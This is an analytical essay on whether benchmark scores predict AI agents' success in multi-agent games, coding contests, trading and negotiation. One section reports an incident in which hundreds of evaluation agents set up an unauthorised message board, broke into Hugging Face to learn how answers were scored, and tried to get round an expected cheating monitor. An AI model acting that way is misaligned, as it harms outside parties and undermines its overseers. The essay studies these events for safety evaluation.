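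*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) proves that long cycles exist in a broad class of games and examines nine real games. In the title's image, height stands for skill and width for the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, so cycles matter most among players of middling skill. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found this shape in chess data, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. A rating could therefore correctly predict that a champion will beat a beginner, yet wrongly predict the winner between two average players.

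*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that a milder problem than cycles is more common. If A beats B three times out of four and B beats C three times out of four, Elo multiplies the two 3-to-1 odds and predicts that A will beat C nine times out of ten. In a real game, A might beat C only eight times out of ten. Elo would still rank the players correctly, but its predicted win rate would be wrong.

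### Agent Island

Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, had language models play a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven agents with anonymous names talk in private, make a public case for staying, and vote one player out. After five such rounds, two finalists are left, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. An agent that betrays others to survive may therefore lose their votes in the final. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. A selection:

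| Model | Skill | 95% interval | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 3.73 to 7.97 | 68 of 152 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 2.07 to 4.57 | 77 of 249 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.86 | 1.84 to 4.21 | 69 of 249 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.52 | 1.69 to 3.60 | 68 of 254 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.07 | 1.38 to 3.05 | 58 of 268 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.50 | 0.71 to 2.69 | 12 of 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.34 to 1.30 | 11 of 90 |
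| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.44 | 0.13 to 0.96 | 4 of 55 |

GPT-5.5 won 45% of games, compared with the 14% (one in seven) expected by chance. It leads GPT-5.2 by about 104 Elo points, which implies a 64% chance of beating it head to head.

Murphy doesn't compare this order with a capability index, but a rough comparison is possible. Epoch AI's index ranks GPT-5.4 above GPT-5.2, while Agent Island ranks them the other way round. Their skill intervals in Agent Island overlap so much that this difference could easily be chance, and even if the estimates were exact, GPT-5.2 would beat GPT-5.4 only 55% of the time. The index and the game both rank o3 above Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two models' intervals overlap in both lists. Neither pair is much evidence about whether the index predicts results in the game.

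#### Votes for one's own family

Murphy also found that, in finals between models from different companies, eliminated players were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company than players from other companies were (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The players had anonymous names, so perhaps models tend to vote for arguments similar to their own.

The preference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists, 10.4 for Google's, 7.5 for xAI's and 3.7 for Anthropic's. Only the OpenAI figure is clearly different from zero, although Murphy describes the effect as concentrated in the first three companies. The data can't show that Anthropic's models, which cooperated most in Affonso's games, are fairer jurors than Google's.

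This preference is a problem for the ratings, because Plackett-Luce assumes that a player's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. Suppose an OpenAI model and a rival in the final would otherwise be equally likely to get each vote. If two of the five jurors are OpenAI models, none come from the rival's company, and all vote independently, a preference of 15.7 points raises the OpenAI model's chance of winning from 50% to about 62%. Many of the players were OpenAI models, so the preference probably raised their ratings somewhat. It can't explain why GPT-5.5 is rated so far above GPT-5.2, however, since both would benefit.

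Murphy acknowledges that the scoring ignores such effects. The stakes were also low, because the models received no reward for winning.

### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and the data science site Kaggle, began with three games. The designers took quite different precautions against luck in each:

| Game | Main source of luck | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
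| Chess | White moves first | 40 games per pair, 20 with each colour |
| Poker, two players | The cards | 20,000 hands per pair, with every deal played twice and the seats swapped |
| Werewolf, eight players | Secret roles on two unequal teams | About 31,000 games, with a separate skill estimate for each role |

In Werewolf, two players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. A model that is often assigned a favourable role would win more games without being a better player.

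The poker contest gave each of ten models about 180,000 hands, compared with about 3,800 per model in an earlier contest, PokerBattle. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so the larger contest's error should be about seven times smaller, even before counting the effect of swapping seats. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues mention PokerBattle as early evidence that larger models and better reasoners play better poker, but nine models and so few hands can provide only weak evidence.

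The rules also affect what a rating measures. In the chess contest, models get the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. A model that fails to produce a legal move in four attempts loses. The rating therefore partly measures how reliably a model keeps track of the board, and giving models a list of legal moves might change the rankings.

Public exhibitions are worse evidence than the full rankings. OpenAI's o3 won Game Arena's first chess exhibition, according to Chessdom. The event was an eight-model knockout, in which a favourite with a 70% chance of winning each match would win all three only 34% of the time. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* therefore said the final ranking would come from a contest in which every model plays every other many times.

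#### Two models with the same index score

The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in all three games at the time. Gemini 3 Flash has one of the lower ratings in Agent Island, however, so its lead in those games may not reflect a general talent for contests.

The comparison with GPT-5.2 is especially useful, because the version of the Artificial Analysis index in Kim and colleagues' study of agent teams gave both models a score of 75:

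| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2's expected score against Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 75 | 75 | (no opponent) |
| Chess rating | 933 | 1297 | 11% |
| Agent Island skill | 3.10 | 0.44 | 88% |

Each model is a heavy favourite in one of the two contests, although the index alone would suggest that both are even. The models may have run with different reasoning settings in the three tests, which could explain some of this, but hardly a complete reversal.

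Among the eight models with both a published chess rating and an Agent Island rating, one rating doesn't predict the other either. The rank correlation is −0.05, though with so few models the true value could be anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive. Claude Opus 4.5 has 236 points in chess, over a thousand fewer than Gemini 3 Flash, but its skill rating in Agent Island is nearly four times Gemini 3 Flash's. The difference between board games and social games doesn't fully explain this, because Gemini 3 Flash was near the top in Werewolf, which also depends on persuasion and votes.

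*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Game Arena now combines ten games into one rating. Each game counts equally, however many matches it had, so a quick game can't dominate the total. But a single rating can't preserve differences between games. If chess and Agent Island were the only two games, the combined rating would make GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash almost exactly equal, although they aren't evenly matched in either game. Plomecka and colleagues also keep separate ratings for each game, and they had 15 researchers score the games on six kinds of demand, from planning to understanding other minds.

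In some of their ten games, perfect play removes skill from the result. In Four in a Row, the player who moves first can force a win, and in checkers two perfect players always draw. As models approach perfect play in Four in a Row, the winner increasingly depends on who starts. Playing every match twice, with the order reversed the second time, makes the contest fair, but two perfect models would then split their games, and no solo score could distinguish them.

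### Contests between programs

In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models wrote programs that competed against each other in tournaments of 15 rounds. In each round, both models edited their code, the programs competed, and the models received records of the competition to learn from. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments across six games, including poker and a battle between simulated tanks. The models had no memory between rounds except the notes they left in their own files.

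| Model | Overall rating | Best place in a game | Worst place in a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1st | 4th |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1st | 4th |
| o3 | 1343 | 1st | 3rd |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 2nd | 6th (tied) |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 2nd | 8th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 4th | 7th |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 5th | 8th |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 6th | 8th |

For the three models whose index positions came up earlier, CodeClash gives the same order as Epoch AI's index, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the gaps differ in size. The index intervals of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro overlap, while their CodeClash ratings imply that o3 would win 78% of tournaments between them.

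An ordinary coding test would have been a worse predictor. In Kim and colleagues' small sample of software repairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone solved one more problem than GPT-5, but in CodeClash, GPT-5 should beat Gemini 2.5 Pro about four times out of five. Fixing a bug that someone has described is apparently a different skill from working out why a program keeps losing. Yang and colleagues found that most models changed their code without good evidence from the records, and that o3 did so in almost 80% of rounds. o3 still came third, so even this plausible weakness was a poor predictor of who would win.

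Models seemed to have trouble recovering from a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to reconsider a failed strategy. They may be right, but the figures would look similar if models never changed. Suppose a model wins every round against weak opponents and loses every round against strong ones. It would never win after a loss, because a loss would mean that it was facing a strong opponent.

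The final ranking was much the same with six programs in the arena at once as with two, but the winner changed more often from one round to the next, 48% of the time compared with 18%. Part of that difference comes simply from having more players. Among equal players, the winner would change 83% of the time with six players and 50% with two.

#### Fixed opponents and live ones

Yang and colleagues also tested models against ladders of programs written by people. A model had to beat each program before it could face the next, and the human programs never changed. This is close to a single-agent evaluation of the same skill, so comparing the ladder results with the results of contests between models could show directly whether such an evaluation predicts them.

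The paper is inconsistent about whether the four models rank in the same order on the ladders as they do against each other. It describes GPT-5 mini's ranks, 57 of 58 in one game and 260 of 264 in the other, as the best results. If they are, the two orders are nearly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.8 in both games. But the paper also says that the two orders are broadly consistent. That would be true if rank 1 were the strongest human program, in which case GPT-5 mini's results would be the worst and the correlation would be +0.8. The paper is clearer that no model finished either ladder and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not win a single round against an expert's program.

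#### Core War

One of the CodeClash games is Core War, which dates from 1984. Two or more programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. The last one running wins. In CodeClash, GPT-5 mini came last in this game although it came second in two others. (The Core War ratings need some caution. They put GPT-5 far behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in a separate Core War comparison of three models, GPT-5 won more rounds.)

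Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to breed Core War programs. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, repeatedly alters existing programs, and the variants that fight best survive. Programs that the model wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7% of 294 human-written opponents on average. Kumar and colleagues then bred a specialist against each of the 294 opponents:

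| Measure | Share of human programs |
|---|---|
| Beaten or tied by at least one of the specialists | 96.3% |
| Beaten or tied by an average specialist | 27.9% |

The same model wrote all the specialist programs, so its benchmark score would predict the same result for each. A program's success depended mainly on whether it faced the opponent it had trained for. Someone who can choose from a large collection of programs after seeing the opponent has an enormous advantage over someone who must use one program against every opponent.

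Kumar and colleagues then bred programs in rounds, against one or more winners of earlier rounds. When each new program had to beat only the latest winner, there were many three-way cycles. Training against up to ten earlier winners reduced the number of cycles by 77%. It also produced programs that did well against human opponents they had not faced before, including one that beat 80% of these opponents. Cycles therefore depend on how the players trained as well as on the game.

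Larger language models brought no significant improvement in Kumar and colleagues' preliminary tests, but the choice of model made a big difference in CodeClash. A likely reason is that Kumar and colleagues' breeding method makes a thousand attempts per round and uses a simulator to pick the best, while a CodeClash model submits one edited program per round and has to judge for itself whether that program is any good. A lot of trial and error with reliable feedback can partly make up for a weaker model.

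A program's success could be partly predicted without running a match. A simple statistical model given only a program's code accounted for 46% of the variation in the share of human opponents that the program beat or tied. The model predicts average success, so it would not help predict who wins within a cycle, where every program has the same average.

#### Security competitions

In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines attacked and defended software without human help. Machines were scored on attack, defence and keeping their own services running, so a machine could lose points if its defences slowed its software down. A system named Mayhem malfunctioned during part of the final but still won, because it had built an early lead and because leaving working services alone earned points.

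In DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which Team Atlanta won in 2025, systems built around language models earned points for finding and repairing flaws in widely used software, and they didn't attack each other. The event resembled a set of single-agent evaluations, since one system's success depended little on what its rivals did. Neither competition can show how well a model's benchmark score predicts a win, because the teams entered systems that included a great deal of other software.

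### Trading and negotiation

Trading in financial markets is a contest with real consequences. Two years of experiments with trading agents mostly show how hard it is to tell skill from luck. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) gave 21 models live prices and news for 50 trading days and compared their returns with their LMArena ratings. The rank correlation was 0.054 for US stocks and −0.38 on Polymarket, a site for betting on events.

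Yu and colleagues interpret this as a gap between general ability and financial skill, and note that higher-rated models often did worse on Polymarket. But with only 21 models, the confidence interval around the correlation of −0.38 runs from about −0.7 to 0.1, so there may be no relationship, or one too weak to notice. Success in one market didn't carry over to the other either. GPT-4.1 had the highest return in stocks, 6.25%, but lost 34% on Polymarket.

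The stock returns of all 21 models lay within 4.5 percentage points of each other. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) found that two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. The two studies covered different periods, but since one model can produce a spread this large by chance, the returns are a weak basis for ranking the 21 models. In Wang's 91 runs, no model showed a statistically significant gain beyond what its exposure to the market and to certain types of stock would explain.

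Results match the models' general ranking a little more closely when the models have to do research rather than simply trade. In Qian, Jiang and colleagues' *Quant-Arena* (2026), models developed trading strategies using data from 2022 and 2023, and the researchers then tested those strategies on data from 2024. GPT-6 Astra, one of the highest-scoring models on capability indices, came first of nine. Still, no model did better than investing the same amount in every stock.

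None of these trading tests is strictly a contest. Yu and colleagues assume that an agent's trades are too small to move prices, so one model's purchase never affects the price another pays. That assumption would fail if thousands of copies of a popular model all bought the same stock.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament in which agents for freight companies and their customers negotiated prices with each other. Nine language models lost clearly to the two best conventional programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. The models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters, so the result can't be used to predict how the strongest models would do. But it shows that a general-purpose model can lose to a specialised program that would fail almost any general benchmark.

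In the same tournament, one agent's success depended heavily on the setting. When carriers were scarce, this agent, which was trained by trial and error, beat all eight rival designs and made a deal 62% of the time. When customers were scarce and carriers had to compete for them, the same agent made a deal only 16% of the time. It had presumably learned to hold out for a good price, which works only when the other side has no alternative.

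An agent's instructions also affect its results. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people competed by writing prompts for language-model negotiators, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. Warmth, dominance and planning affected how well the agents did, much as they do for human negotiators. A score for the underlying model can't reflect which of these qualities the user's prompt will ask for.

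### Wide gaps and narrow ones

In CodeClash, a model's overall skill rating predicts how the highest-rated models rank against the lowest-rated ones in each game, but not how the highest-rated models rank against each other. The three models with the highest overall ratings rank above the two with the lowest in all six games, so the rating is right in all 36 comparisons. Among the top three, it gives the right order in 9 of 18 comparisons, which is no better than chance. The test favors the overall rating, because the rating is based on the same six games.

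A small advantage also matters more in a longer contest. A player with a 55% chance of winning each game wins the majority of 15 independent games about 65% of the time, and of 101 games about 84% of the time. A company that runs thousands of small auctions may therefore profit from a slightly better model, while one that negotiates a single large contract will hardly notice the difference. Both would need to know that the model is better at that kind of auction or negotiation, against the opponents it will meet.

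## What deployed groups of agents have shown

Companies already run hundreds or thousands of agents, and some have published accounts of what those agents did. These reports can show that something happens at a scale few laboratory experiments reach. They usually can't show what would have happened with another model or a different number of agents, because the events happened once and nobody ran a comparison. Companies also choose what to publish, and they rarely report on an ordinary week in which the agents did their jobs.

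### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 agents running OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during what OpenAI had set up as a single-agent evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their report and OpenAI's own technical report both came out on August 26.

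In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. It had switched off some of its product safeguards to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

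Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the required way. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could exchange messages. About 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in five days. By July 11, hundreds of them had turned to Hugging Face, hoping to find clues about how ExploitGym scores its answers. Activity dropped sharply the next day, when many runs ended at once for reasons the investigators don't know, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

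Wijk and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scoring program, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The researchers estimate that the main motive was information about scoring for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI, by contrast, describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the classification in detail and found the two motives hard to tell apart, so the accounts may differ less than they seem to.

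The figure of 21 understates how much agents helped each other in everyday work on the board. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. Some agents ran experiments that put their own task at risk. One hesitated to end its run for the group's benefit while it had a large budget left, then concluded that its own chances were poor anyway: "Sacrifice rational." By contrast, OpenAI's older model o3 often withheld information in the company game that it could have shared at no loss to itself. The research model's training in collaboration is a likely explanation for the difference, and a general capability score would not reveal that training.

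Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part, and another avoided damaging Hugging Face's servers but carried on with the intrusion. Consulting the group may occasionally have helped. One agent considering emailing a dataset's owner first asked the board for consent, and the agents dropped the idea on ethical grounds.

#### What the group added

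The agents learned some things that no agent could have learned alone. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees the scoring. But an agent could use the board to arrange for information about the scoring to reach the others after its run ended. Wijk and colleagues think that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the board's milestones alone, but they did not test this experimentally.

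The group also developed an organisation, with one agent acting as a coordinator. This agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. It took on the role after an earlier agent with the same task handed over its notes to it because it had a much larger budget left. Benchmark scores could not have identified the coordinator in advance, because nearly all the other agents were copies of the same model.

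The agents could have passed without most of this effort. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to produce the codes that ExploitGym expects. But many had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a model would read their records and reject any code obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways around this check, which OpenAI had never switched on. An agent that submitted a code from the board on the first day would have passed. Some may have done so, since Wijk and colleagues didn't look closely at what agents finally submitted. But the mistaken belief was widespread on the board, presumably in part because copies of one model tend to share their mistakes.

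### What testing agents one at a time could have shown

A high score on ExploitGym indicates that an agent has the skills to attack real systems, but not whether it will use them on a target outside its task.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages that drew agents away from their goal. Solo results are informative about the impossible tasks, and someone who had them could have guessed fairly well which agents would look for help. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed, although agents that run for longer have more time to come across a message board.

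Records of individual runs had contained warnings since May. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking other agents to upload it. In late June, OpenAI staff traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board in an ExploitGym run, and advised that the run could continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases had risen sharply. A forecaster would have learned more from these records of the agents' behaviour than from the number of tasks they solved.

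Small tests can easily miss such behaviour. Suppose that one isolated agent in 10,000 starts a message board. A test with 100 agents then has a 1% chance of including one that does, while a run with 20,000 agents has an 86% chance. Once the board exists, the agents that join it don't have to be unusual. Of the 533 agents that had been on the real board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. (The true rate at which agents start boards is unknown. Counting the boards would underestimate it, because an agent that finds an existing board has little reason to start another.)

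A test with only one real agent could still measure its willingness to join an attack, if the agent found a board already full of scripted messages. The teamwork benchmark uses scripted teammates in a similar way, and the flagship models it tested nearly always resisted pressure to take a dangerous shortcut. That result is hard to reconcile with 90% participation in an attack. But the benchmark didn't include the research model, and one teammate urging something dangerous may be easier to resist than hundreds of agents already working on a project.

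After the incident, OpenAI added an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the software and instructions from OpenAI's products cut this rate by a factor of more than 100. But the risk also depends on the number of agents. If the rate is 100 times lower and 100 times as many agents are running, the expected number of attackers is the same, even before any of them recruits others. Testing whether they recruit others requires agents that can interact, as they could in Anthropic's laboratory swarms. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

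The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the findings about motives. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they took a while to catch some of its errors. The research model's 95% share doesn't show that it was more prone to join than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the share depends on how many agents of each kind were running.

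### Two versions of Cursor's swarm

Comparing two groups of agents that run the same model on the same task shows how much their organisation matters. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports such a comparison from Cursor, which makes AI programming tools. Cursor tested an old and a new version of its software for organising swarms. Each had to build a copy of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without the original code or internet access. Cursor then measured how many of the millions of queries in a hidden test suite each copy answered correctly.

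In both versions, planner agents divide up the work and worker agents carry it out. The new version requires planners to make design decisions themselves and record them in shared documents. A neutral agent settles merge conflicts, which occur when two agents' changes to the same code can't be combined automatically. When a file gets too big, the system blocks further changes until another agent splits it.

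With Grok 4.5 as both planner and worker, the two versions behaved very differently:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes) in two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 in about two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate components in the program | 54 | 9 |
| Queries answered correctly after four hours | (stopped early) | 80% |

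The figure of about 1,000 commits follows from Lin's statement that the old version worked at roughly 70 times the new one's pace. The old version had about one conflict per commit. If the new version kept up its pace for four hours, it had at most one conflict for every two commits. So most of the drop in conflicts came from making far fewer changes, and the rest came from having fewer conflicts per change. Judging the swarms by activity would have favored the old version, which failed.

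Cursor tried four combinations of models. After four hours, the new version of its swarm scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the combination, and the old version between 11% and 77%. The choice of models therefore changed the score by up to 12 points in the new version and 66 in the old, though the second figure is somewhat exaggerated if the 11% came from the Grok run that Cursor stopped. The new version's better organisation seems to have made the score depend less on the quality of the individual models. In Anthropic's game-building swarms, by contrast, assigning roles made little difference. The results may differ because Cursor also changed the tools that agents use to combine their work.

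The four combinations exclude GPT-5.6 Sol, which Cursor had wanted to use as its leading model. In the swarm, it went into runaway spirals unlike anything the other models produced, so Cursor used the older GPT-5.5 instead. Lin thinks the newer model takes the wording of instructions more literally, and Cursor had no time to adapt the prompts. Including GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have made the range of scores much wider than 12 points. A buyer who upgraded to the newer model without changing the prompts could have ended up with a worse swarm.

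The remaining models differed more in cost than in score. GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. Claude Opus 4.8 as planner with Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. All four combinations eventually passed the entire test suite with the new version. This suggests that a strong planner can direct much cheaper workers without losing quality, at least when the manual specifies the product in detail.

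Swarms can differ even when their final scores are the same. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both versions of the swarm eventually passed every test, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines of code for the database engine and the new one wrote 9,908, a difference that would matter to anyone maintaining the program.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Cursor was assessing its own product, and it changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which changes helped. Lin reports no repeat runs. Lin also gives no score for a single agent on the same task, so we can't tell whether the swarm did better than one agent or only cost more to produce the same database.

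### Agents that traded real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to a proper experiment. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

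In one of the all-Opus markets, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the real goods. They never carried out the deals from the mixed markets, so no one lost money by having a weaker agent. But the agents in those markets worked from the same interviews and offered the same goods, and random assignment makes the comparison between models fairly trustworthy.

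In the mixed markets, people with an agent running the stronger model, Opus, completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each a difference of 12% to 13% of the mean price of about $20. An item offered by Opus was also about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference could be due to chance.

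The two price effects nearly cancel out. If the buyer and the seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the estimates imply that the price rises by only 23 cents. A better agent therefore improves its owner's price mainly while the other side has a worse one, as one would expect when the two compete over the price.

In the same study, Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, but these averages don't control for which items were sold, so Haiku agents may have bought more expensive things.

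People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for other people, on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Their satisfaction would therefore have been a poor way to find out which model bargains better.

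Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. Bargaining style did matter in the much larger contest between prompted negotiators, so the market may have been too small to show an effect.

Project Deal supports the view that more capable models bargain better, but only for a wide gap in capability, since it compared one company's strongest model with its smallest. The result is not evidence that a buyer could use a benchmark table to choose between two leading models for bargaining. The traders were also colleagues who had volunteered, and the market put them under little pressure to exploit each other.

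### Moltbook and the problem of human posters

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, where people are mostly supposed to watch. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 accounts there for a month. Accounts posted more after receiving many upvotes, and their posts then drifted away from the personality they had declared. Hostile posts early in a thread led to more conflict in later replies, although accounts tended to stop replying rather than escalate a quarrel.

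Those findings describe large groups of agents only if the accounts were all agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), another study of the site, found one account that had posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes around the clock. That rate suggests a program, but the study did not verify that every account was non-human. An account can also combine the two, with a program that usually posts by itself and an owner who sometimes tells it what to write.

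*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to distinguish autonomous accounts from those that people operated by the timing of their activity. An interruption to the service provided a check, because owners had to log their agents back in, and this affected the two kinds of account differently. The site's much-discussed posts about AI consciousness came from accounts with clear signs of human involvement, so they were not reliable evidence of what agents do when left together.

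The accounts that looked autonomous rarely formed relationships. When one commented on another's post, the other almost never reciprocated, and reciprocity was 23 times lower than in human social networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) likewise found that early activity looked more like many accounts posting in parallel than like sustained conversation. The OpenAI agents, by contrast, had coordinators, assignments and personal mailboxes within days. They had similar tasks and a common obstacle, so they could benefit from each other's messages, while a Moltbook account can keep posting without needing a reply. But the two groups also ran different models with different instructions, and neither can be reliably inferred from an account's posts, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the situation.
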